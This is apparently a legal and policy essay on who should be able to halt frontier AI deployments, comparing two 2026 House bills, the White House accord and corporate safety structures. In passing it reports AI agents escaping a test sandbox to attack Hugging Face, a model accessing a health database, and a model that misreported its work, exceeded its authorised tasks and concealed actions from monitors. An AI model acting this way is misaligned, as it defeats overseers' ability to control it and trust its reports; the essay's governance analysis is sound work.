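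### When a voluntary review becomes a licence

The June order made the voluntary review much harder to refuse. By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026).

The administration has since completed the review framework, which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of today's most advanced ones. That seems much broader than the June executive order's tests of hacking ability and would probably include almost every new frontier model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether participating developers could still share their models with other governments.

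The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The administration's formal answer is a clause in its executive order that rules out a licensing requirement. The clause is legally correct, since the order sets no penalty for declining a review. But a developer deciding whether to decline has to consider what happened to Anthropic, and the clause does not protect it from another letter from the Commerce Department.

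In some ways the arrangement is worse for developers than licensing. A drug company that wins approval knows what standard it met, and the regulator has to follow a set procedure to withdraw the drug. Fable 5 had gone through a government review but was still off the market within days of its release. The public also benefits less than it would from licensing, because outsiders cannot check whether the tests are demanding or whether officials are lenient with companies they like.

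### Two bills that would create a stop order

Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to write proper standards for it. Two U.S. House bills from July 2026 attempt this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has a long section on emergency orders in addition to the private verifiers discussed earlier. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

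| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Trigger | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already occurred, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million |
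| Consultation | Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot block the order | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence |
| Duration | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable without limit | No end date |
| Burden of proof | The secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Not stated |
| Appeal within the department | Developer applies within 10 days; secretary decides within 30 | Developer petitions within 48 hours; the order stays in force; silence after five days counts as refusal |
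| Court | Federal district court in Washington, but only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
| Report to Congress | Copy of each order within three days; summary every six months | Report on each order, with no deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |

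Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order could stop the model or restrict only certain users, purposes or channels. By default, it would also cover modified versions and later models trained on the original's output, so the developer could not avoid it by relabelling the system.

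A developer that asked for a hearing would see the information the secretary had relied on. The secretary could then issue a final order, with written findings and conditions for lifting it, but only while the provisional order was still in force. If the danger passed or the developer met the conditions, the secretary would have to lift the order.

Several of these safeguards are weaker than they look. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase to mean only enough information to support a reasonable belief, and a court might well read it that way here. The secretary also has to prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has published methods for making one, so a secretary who published none would never need an assessment.

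The word "imminent" may not restrict the secretary much either. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which describes the risk rather than the disaster. A model that could help someone make a pathogen next year arguably poses a present risk today. This reading would rightly let the secretary act before a developer published dangerous weights, but it would also allow action against almost any model with a foreseeable and serious danger.

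The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem, because the secretary could act only after an incident. If a developer was about to publish weights that could help an amateur build a weapon, the secretary would have to wait for an incident to occur. But some of the incidents the act lists involve no harm, such as a model concealing an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Frontier models sometimes do these things in trivial ways, so the main protection against overreaction is the requirement that an order be proportionate.

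Lieu's bill would be more useful for making a shutdown possible. Large providers would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model or moving its users to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and officials would verify that it had complied.

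Neither bill would have done much about the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing. Officials could have argued that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped the sandbox, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the secretary would have had to find a risk of harm on a far larger scale. Since OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents were responsible, no official could have ordered it to stop them in time.

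### Who finds the danger, and for how long

The research on emergency powers supports having one body decide that an emergency exists and another use the powers. Neither bill does this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary decides whether a danger exists, issues the order, rules on the developer's objection and decides whether to renew the order. The secretary may appoint a hearing officer, who would work for the same department. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consult two other senior officials, but the president can dismiss all three. A developer's petition goes back to the secretary who issued the order.

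Court review would provide the separation, but under the FRONTIER Act it would come late. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. That could take 45 days, and the court would have another 10 after the developer sued to set a timetable. If the secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the courts might never review it. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could end without ordinary judicial review. The AI Kill Switch Act, though cruder in most respects, would let a developer go straight to the appeals court.

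Once a FRONTIER Act case reached a judge, the order would normally stay in force during the case. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to persuade a judge before a model had to stop.

The FRONTIER Act handles time limits much better than the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no sunset, so an order could continue for years without anyone deciding that it should. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order ends unless the secretary acts, and the secretary cannot issue successive provisional orders on the same facts. But the secretary can renew a final order every 90 days for as long as he or she keeps finding a danger, much as presidents renew national emergencies year after year. Even without a renewal, an order could last 135 days in total, and by then the model might have little commercial value left.

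Neither bill requires Congress to vote at any stage. A vote is a poor way to decide whether any single product is safe, including one company's model, so a judge is probably the better choice to approve renewals. The secretary would then have to show that the danger still existed. Congress could vote only on orders that covered a whole class of models, since these would amount to a new policy.

The bills also differ on disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to send every order, along with any written decision to skip notice, to four congressional committees within three days. Final orders and renewals would have to be made public, with sensitive details removed, but provisional orders would not. The public might therefore know as little about a short shutdown as it did about the June order before the leak. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress but not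 publication, and would exempt non-public information supplied by companies from freedom of information laws.

These checks all protect developers against a mistaken order. The public has almost no protection if the secretary ignores a real danger, and the same is true under Anthropic's draft. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a guide to the FRONTIER Act, describes a verifier's warning as a referral for the secretary's "consideration". Requiring the secretary to answer in writing by a deadline, with a copy to the same committees, would at least put a refusal on record.

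### The Senate talks

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar took part in bipartisan Senate talks in September about letting the government block an AI model, with the company able to challenge the block in court. Like the FRONTIER Act, this would leave it to the developer to sue. It could work better if the developer could go to court from the first day and the block ended after a short period unless a judge confirmed it.

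No agreement had been reached by December. If the current Congress doesn't pass the two House bills before it ends in early January, they will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will also take over the Senate, so Thune, the majority leader, and Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, will lose control over which bills come to a vote. Any agreement they reach now may not survive in the same form.

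### The case for letting the executive decide

The executive's greatest advantage over courts and legislatures is information. Suppose an intelligence agency learns on a Friday night that a hostile group is using a public model to break into a power grid's controls. A cabinet secretary could have the group's accounts cut off before morning. A judge can also issue an order within hours, but the government would first have to find one cleared to see the intelligence and explain it well enough to justify the order. A legislature would take longer still.

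Putting one secretary in charge also lets voters know whom to hold responsible if a dangerous model is left running. Alexander Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 70 (1788) that a single executive can act quickly and secretly, while members of a committee can blame one another for a mistake. The FRONTIER Act follows this reasoning by letting the secretary issue an order without the under secretary's agreement.

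But responsibility requires a named person to give reasons in public, and that did not happen in June. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) attributed the decision to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but much of the explanation came from a former official and an anonymous one. Hamilton's argument therefore supports a signed, published order at least as much as it supports executive control.

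A mistaken shutdown is also usually easier to reverse than a mistaken deployment. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid. This justifies letting officials act on incomplete evidence for a few days. But a shutdown can still do harm. Gizmodo reports an objection that the June order deprived American security specialists of a tool for defending their systems. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

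Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

### Pressure on disfavoured firms

Amodei had reason to worry about favouritism, because Anthropic was already in court against the Defense Department over being designated a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the company's complaint that the department wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

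The evidence that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility is mixed. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But less than two weeks later, news emerged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also awaiting approval, which counts against the idea that officials cared only about Anthropic. Still, delaying a launch is milder than withdrawing a product that customers already depend on. An official may have had both a grudge and a sincere fear about security, and a secret order makes it impossible to tell how much each mattered.

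The threat of a stop order can put pressure on a company even if the government never issues one. A developer that sells to the government, or hopes to, might drop a safety limit or stop criticising a minister to avoid an order, and no court would see that bargain. Competitors could also exploit the power. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, points out that all software has vulnerabilities and asks whether the government can switch off a company's AI model whenever anyone reports one.

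The FRONTIER Act would help by making its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. But the rule would apply only if that risk was a substantial part of the reason for the order. A government that wanted to avoid the hearing and time limits could cite foreign military use instead, as the June letter did, and the developer would have to prove that this reason was a pretext.

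Congress could make such pretexts harder to sustain by requiring officials to state in every order whether other available models have the same dangerous ability and, if so, why those models may stay in use. Whether other models had the same ability was the central factual dispute in June. Anthropic claimed that rival models could find the same flaws and warned, in a statement quoted by LBC, that the government's standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone. Under the proposed requirement, the department would have had to show what made Fable 5 different, restrict the other models too, or withdraw the order.

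## Where the comparison fails when the decision-maker is a private firm

The Commerce Department had to cite a law before it could restrict Fable 5, even if it fit poorly, while Anthropic had not needed one to release the model. The research on emergency powers concerns governments, and a private developer differs from a government in what it may do without permission, what happens when a restriction ends, which rights it can claim, who holds the evidence, how many others can do the same thing, and whom it answers to. Some of these differences weaken the lessons from emergency powers, while others only change how to apply them.

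### Acting without permission

The executive branch may do only what the constitution or a statute allows, whereas a firm may do anything that no law forbids. The steel companies in *Youngstown* therefore had to show only that no law allowed the seizure, not that it was unwise. In June 2026 Anthropic was offering its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had just added 150 more organisations. Its choice of who could use a model with strong hacking abilities affected everyone else's security. But no official had to approve the list, and a bank that Anthropic left off it had nowhere to appeal.

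A court therefore cannot annul a release merely because nobody authorised it. The challenger has to find a law that the release breaks, and if the legislature has not written one, the developer wins. A firm thus remains free to act when Congress is gridlocked, whereas a president who needs a new power may not get it.

The best reply is that a firm's freedom also comes from the law, which can limit it. In "Property and Sovereignty" (1927), the legal philosopher Morris Cohen argued that owners who can withhold what others need have a power over them much like a government's. Companies also once needed permission for each line of business. In 1875 Britain's House of Lords held that a firm whose founding document let it make railway carriages had no power to finance a railway in Belgium, so its contract to do so was void. Most companies can now do any lawful business. A legislature that required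 a licence for certain AI deployments would restore the older rule for them, and the developer would need permission as a minister does.

American judges are unlikely to impose such limits by themselves. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a shipbuilding company that owned a town could not stop a Jehovah's Witness from handing out leaflets on its pavements, because the company ran the town much as a public authority would. The Court has since narrowed that principle, ruling 5 to 4 in 2019 that the Constitution's free speech rules did not bind a private body running public-access television channels in Manhattan, because governments have not traditionally and exclusively done that job. Governments have not traditionally built AI models either, so the same reasoning would probably exempt AI companies.

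Some scholars would regulate powerful firms as utilities instead. The criteria in K. Sabeel Rahman's "The New Utilities" (2018) are that a firm benefits greatly from size, supports many other activities and has users who could easily be exploited. Frontier developers increasingly meet these criteria. But utility law mostly deals with companies that overcharge customers or refuse to serve them, whereas a dangerous deployment harms people because the company supplies the product. Utility law would therefore help a bank that Anthropic left off its list more than the victim of a bank robbery carried out with Mythos.

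### When a restriction ends

A sunset clause restores the normal legal position. For a government's emergency powers, that is the cautious outcome, because the government's ordinary legal limits return and people are usually safer from abuse. But when an order against an AI developer expires, the developer regains its ordinary freedom and can go ahead with the risky deployment.

American drug law has run into this problem. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all close chemical relatives of fentanyl, because traffickers kept altering the drug slightly to avoid existing bans. The order could last only two years without action by Congress. As the deadline approached, legislators had to pass a law or let prosecutors lose a tool against drugs that were as dangerous as before. They extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. Letting the ban lapse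 was risky enough that Congress mostly kept postponing the decision, rather than reconsidering the restriction as supporters of sunsets hope legislators will.

A legislature can avoid the problem by putting the end date on the permission instead of the ban. The developer would have to show periodically that a high-risk deployment was still safe enough to continue. This makes prohibition the default, which would be intolerable for ordinary software, so the legislature would have to define clearly which deployments the law covers. If an agency has only a temporary power to halt models, the halt could end in stages, with access restored to selected users before the public.

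### Free speech, due process and property

Unlike a ministry, a company can assert constitutional rights against its own legislature, and American developers could use three of these rights to resist a block on a model.

A firm's free speech claim is strongest when officials punish it for its opinions, as Judge Lin found the Defense Department had done to Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, would protect much more, arguing that people express themselves in many ways by developing, deploying and using AI. It worries that a president could withdraw a model he considered "too woke", because no statute limits officials to the riskiest uses. It also cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, who has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

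A firm's free-speech claim is much weaker against a narrow rule about what a model can do. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on sharing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function. Model weights are even less like an essay than code is, since they are billions of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can interpret. In 2016 another appeals court refused to let a company repost files for printing a plastic gun while the company challenged a State Department order to remove them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

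Courts would probably uphold a ban on publishing weights that give amateurs serious help with a biological weapon. They would be more suspicious of a licensing office that could refuse any model for vague reasons. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system and held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove its case there. If judges extended that rule to AI models, an American licensing agency would have to work much like the system in Anthropic's draft bill, in which the government needs a judge's approval to block a model.

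Due process, the right to fair procedure, gives a developer a strong claim, but it affects how officials stop a model more than whether they can. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that Chicago did not need to hold a hearing before seizing and destroying 47 barrels of poultry it believed to be rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. A developer can expect more than the right to sue afterwards when officials don't need to act so quickly. President Obama ordered the Chinese-owned firm Ralls to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in 2012, and an appeals court later held that the firm should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.

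A court might therefore excuse the government for giving Anthropic as little as 90 minutes' warning in June, if the danger was real, but it would find it harder to excuse a failure to explain the order afterwards. Anthropic has sued the Defense Department and won one of its two cases, so Cato goes too far in claiming that a company cannot challenge an executive branch that does not disclose its reasons. Still, secrecy makes it harder to prove that an order rests on a pretext.

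Property rights are a firm's weakest ground for resisting a block. When Kansas banned alcohol, a brewery lost about three-quarters of its value, and in 1887 the Supreme Court held that the state owed the brewer no compensation. The Court has since required compensation for some severe restrictions, but mainly on land. In 1992 it noted that people who own goods for sale should expect that new rules may make those goods worthless.

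A developer has a better property claim if the government publishes the developer's secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government might owe the chemical company Monsanto compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. A law can avoid most of this problem by letting inspectors examine weights and logs without publishing them. Free speech law also limits forced disclosure. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined subjects such as hate speech. A duty to report test results or a break-in is more likely to survive, because the company would be reporting facts rather than its opinions.

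European developers have fewer such arguments. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, but judges generally accept proportionate restrictions for public safety.

### Who holds the evidence

Governments keep secrets too, but they have archives, auditors and freedom of information laws. A firm can usually treat its test results as trade secrets. It also designs most of the tests, which makes it "both the creator and primary assessor of its technology", in the words of Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

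The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows why access to a product matters. American regulators tested the company's diesel cars in laboratories, where software in the cars detected the test and reduced emissions. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the difference because they could get ordinary cars, fit them with measuring equipment and drive them. Outsiders can similarly test a public AI model, but not a research model that never leaves the company.

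Employees may know what outsiders do not, but companies can discourage them from speaking. Until the press revealed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with losing their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. Most US whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. Asterisk points out that few federal laws cover AI, so an engineer who finds a dangerous ability during testing may have no protected way to report it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill with the 180-day route to court, would protect a worker who reasonably believes that the company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken.

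In some respects, a firm's records are easier to reach than a government's. A developer cannot classify documents or claim the state secrets privilege that the air force used to withhold its crash report. A legislature can require the developer to open its logs to inspectors, and prosecutors can search its offices. The developer pays most of the experts who examine its models, but a regulator can assign and pay those experts instead, as one did in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

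### Rivals and copies

A country has only one executive, so if its courts or parliament stop that executive from using an emergency power, nobody else can use it. But if an agency stops one AI developer, a competitor may release a similar model a few weeks later. Voluntary agreements have the same problem because they don't bind companies that don't sign. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the September White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both develop AI models.

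Foreign developers are even harder to control. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority moved to block the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but people in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model and run it themselves. The US government had similar trouble containing information in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed much the same information.

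Some restrictions can still be useful. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a law that covers them all may leave no obvious rival free to continue. Foreign firms that want to sell in a large market also have to follow its rules. Even if a competitor eventually releases a model with the same ability, a delay of a few months has some value because software companies can use the time to fix weaknesses the model would expose.

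A developer also has a reason to exaggerate how soon a rival will catch up, so a reviewer should ask for evidence. Blocking a model may achieve little if a comparable one is already available, but if the rival's model is only a rumour, the developer is in effect asking for permission to be first. A law that applies to everyone also spares rivals from having to agree privately to delay their products, which can be risky under competition law.

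### Owners, customers and voters

The Associated Press reported a September 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. They can vote against a president who ignores them, but they can't vote on who runs OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or about $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone injured by an AI system may have an ordinary claim for damages, but cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. The legal form does more to help directors defend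 a costly safety decision against investors who wanted more profit.

A disaster could ruin the company, so its owners have a reason to avoid one. But they can lose no more than they invested, while the victims could lose much more. Anthropic warned in its October IPO filing that damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If the company could not cover the damages itself, the victims or the state would bear the rest of the loss.

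Customers can act faster than voters, who may wait years for an election, and are better placed to notice a faulty product. But they mainly protect themselves. Rai (2026) mentions in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental OpenAI model accessed the database of an Australian health system, whose patients had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. Kate Klonick found a related problem in "The New Governors" (2018), a study of how social media platforms police speech. The platforms had written detailed rules and trained people to apply them, much like a legal system, but users had little direct influence over the rules.

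### OpenAI's board and safety committee

If voters cannot remove a developer's leaders, its board might be able to. In November 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business in which most of the nonprofit's directors held no shares. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back in charge by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

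The directors had an undisputed legal right to act, but nobody whose cooperation they needed accepted the decision. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company surviving. Posner and Vermeule argue that politics restrains presidents more than law does. Their argument fits this case well, except that the political pressure restored the leader instead of restraining him. Their advice to earn trust by giving reasons also applies to the directors, who never fully explained their decision to the staff.

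It is less clear that Altman's dismissal was a failed attempt to stop a dangerous deployment. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in him and had not acted over product safety. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board can hardly review a release it learns about that way, and dismissing the chief executive is a poor substitute for rejecting a product.

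OpenAI has since given its Safety and Security Committee a more precise power. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. Altman was a member when the committee began in May 2024, but he left that September. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

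On paper, this is the closest thing to a veto inside any large American developer. But most of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board after the reorganisation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, so the money it can give away depends on OpenAI's success. The committee's power also concerns releases, so it would not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack unless the committee had used its more general authority over safety measures.

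### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to appoint directors who were willing to do so. The published structure also doesn't give the trust a vote on whether to release a model.

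The trust's majority on Anthropic's board was only nominal in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of these was vacant. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. If the trust's three directors had voted against these three, the chief executive could have broken the tie. The trust could have removed this advantage by filling the vacant seat. Outsiders cannot fully judge how secure the trust's powers are, because the agreement that governs it is not public.

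The October filing describes a new structure for when the company sells shares to the public. The trust would still choose most of the board, but a special share would give the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The company may make its most dangerous decisions long before the special share disappears, which would happen only after the number of remaining founders had stayed below three for 90 days and another 450 days had passed.

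Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee with two members, the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The trust elected both. However, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic plans to use an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

The trust separates some of those who judge risk from those who profit, and protects the company from a takeover by investors who care only about returns. But it resembles a senate that confirms ministers and can't vote on their decisions. Its members also choose their own successors, which makes them independent of shareholders but gives the public no more influence than before.

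### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord sets out four layers of control for its six signatories to adopt. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks whether the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary, and President Trump has described it as "morally binding".

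On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

These layers could catch a mistake that one team missed. An auditor might have asked in late May why OpenAI's agents were leaving messages in Artifactory. But each company picks its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and a narrow test. The accord does not define what counts as failing or require anyone to stop a deployment if the auditor objects. It also leaves unclear, as Cato complains, which agency would judge whether the companies have kept their word.

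A public promise can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors in a listed company can sue over false statements that affect the share price. A developer that announced an independent audit and then ignored it would risk both. But these laws punish deception, so a company can avoid liability by promising little or openly abandoning its promise.

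### A withheld model and an abandoned pledge

On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

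OpenAI's refusal is evidence that a developer can hold back a release without an order from anyone. The timing was awkward, and the company had presumably spent a great deal on the model. But the refusal did less commercial harm than it might have. OpenAI had introduced two other models the week before and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company was also under heavy scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack. And an assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so withholding it probably served OpenAI's commercial interest as well as public safety. A harder test would be whether a firm would withhold an excellent model that customers wanted but that also helped people make weapons.

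Jain also said that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Jain committed the company to safe internal development too, but did not say that the same bar applied there. Staff may still be able to use or test a product that the company withholds from users.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised that the company would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under the previous version, the board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so nobody outside the company's own structure had to agree. A president who wants to escape a constitutional limit usually has to persuade more people.

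Anthropic's reasoning deserves to be taken seriously, because if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the most advanced models will soon come from less careful companies. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic takes the same position in the October filing, where it would let in outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors that it could fall behind its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its research.

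Anthropic's abandoned pledge is a better guide than OpenAI's decision to how far one can rely on voluntary restraint. OpenAI made a decision about one model when restraint did relatively little harm to its business, and it could reverse that decision at any time. Anthropic made its pledge in advance, specifically for situations in which a pause would hurt its business, and gave it up as competition grew. Anthropic's explanation for dropping it is an argument for a legal duty on every developer, because such a duty would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to stop.

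### Which lessons still apply

Whoever judges the danger should not profit from the decision, and this rule works for firms as well as governments. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust follow it only in part. Someone outside the company should therefore make the final judgment on irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. An internal committee is still useful for the many decisions that an outside body would never see or would reach too late.

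The case for forced disclosure also holds for firms, and disclosure matters more for them because no freedom of information law covers them. It faces fewer constitutional obstacles than a veto if officials receive the evidence in confidence. Disclosure rules should cover internal models and protect employees who speak up, because a company might not report what its managers would prefer not to know.

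Where the government itself uses the AI system, the comparison with emergency powers holds almost completely. A police force needs legal authority to act. If its permission to use a system lapses, officers return to their earlier methods. The force cannot claim that the legislature has violated its free speech or taken its property. It also cannot cite competition as a reason to continue, since no rival force will search the same citizens if it stops. O'Keefe's proposal for advance approval by Congress fits this case for the same reasons.

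A government may try to escape these limits by hiring a firm. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but some federal agencies bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. In "Privatization as Delegation" (2003), Gillian Metzger argues that when a government gives private actors power over other people on its behalf, the Constitution should require adequate ways to hold them accountable. For AI, that would mean treating a contractor's system as the government's own whenever officials choose its purpose or act on its results.

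The same principle should apply when officials threaten a company into releasing or withdrawing a model, even if the company's decision is nominally voluntary. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not pressure private firms into punishing speech the government dislikes. If an official threatens a developer with export controls and the developer drops a safety limit as a result, a court should review that decision as the government's.

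## Using several reviewers at once

No single body that might review a deployment is fast, expert, independent and legitimate all at once. Using several together can make decisions better or worse, depending on how the law combines their judgments.

### Two approvals or one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Suppose each of n reviewers independently approves a given kind of project with probability q. In a hierarchy, the project goes ahead with probability q^n. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead with probability 1-(1-q)^n, because it is stopped only if all n reviewers reject it. A hierarchy therefore lets through fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects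 more good ones.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter for AI. Suppose each reviewer passes 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If two reviewers must both approve, 4% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of safe ones (0.9 × 0.9) get through. If either approval is enough, 36% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones get through. The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, 50 of which are dangerous. The results are averages, so some are fractions.

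| Rule | Dangerous models let through, out of 50 | Safe models refused, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 95 |
| Both of two must approve | 2 | 180.5 |
| Either of two may approve | 18 | 9.5 |
| Two of three must approve | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| All three must approve | 0.4 | 257.5 |

Suppose a false refusal does 1 unit of harm and a false approval does C units. Requiring a second approval stops another 8 dangerous models, which prevents 8C units of harm, but it also blocks another 85.5 safe ones, which adds 85.5 units. The second approval therefore reduces total harm only if 8C is more than 85.5, or C is above about 10.7.

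In a 1985 draft of their article, Sah and Stiglitz explain that the two rules differ only in how they treat projects on which the reviewers disagree. Here the reviewers would disagree about 16 dangerous models and 171 safe ones. Blocking all of them would block 10.7 safe models for every dangerous one, which is why the same number appears.

A model that could help an amateur start an epidemic would easily justify a second approval before anyone published its weights. The case is weaker for a gradual release that the developer can withdraw, because a mistake may do much less harm. It also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% were dangerous, a second approval would be worthwhile only if a false approval were at least about 56 times as bad as a false refusal. Even at 5%, a third approval would be worthwhile only if a false approval were more than about 48 times as bad, since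 the first two reviewers would already have stopped most of the dangerous models.

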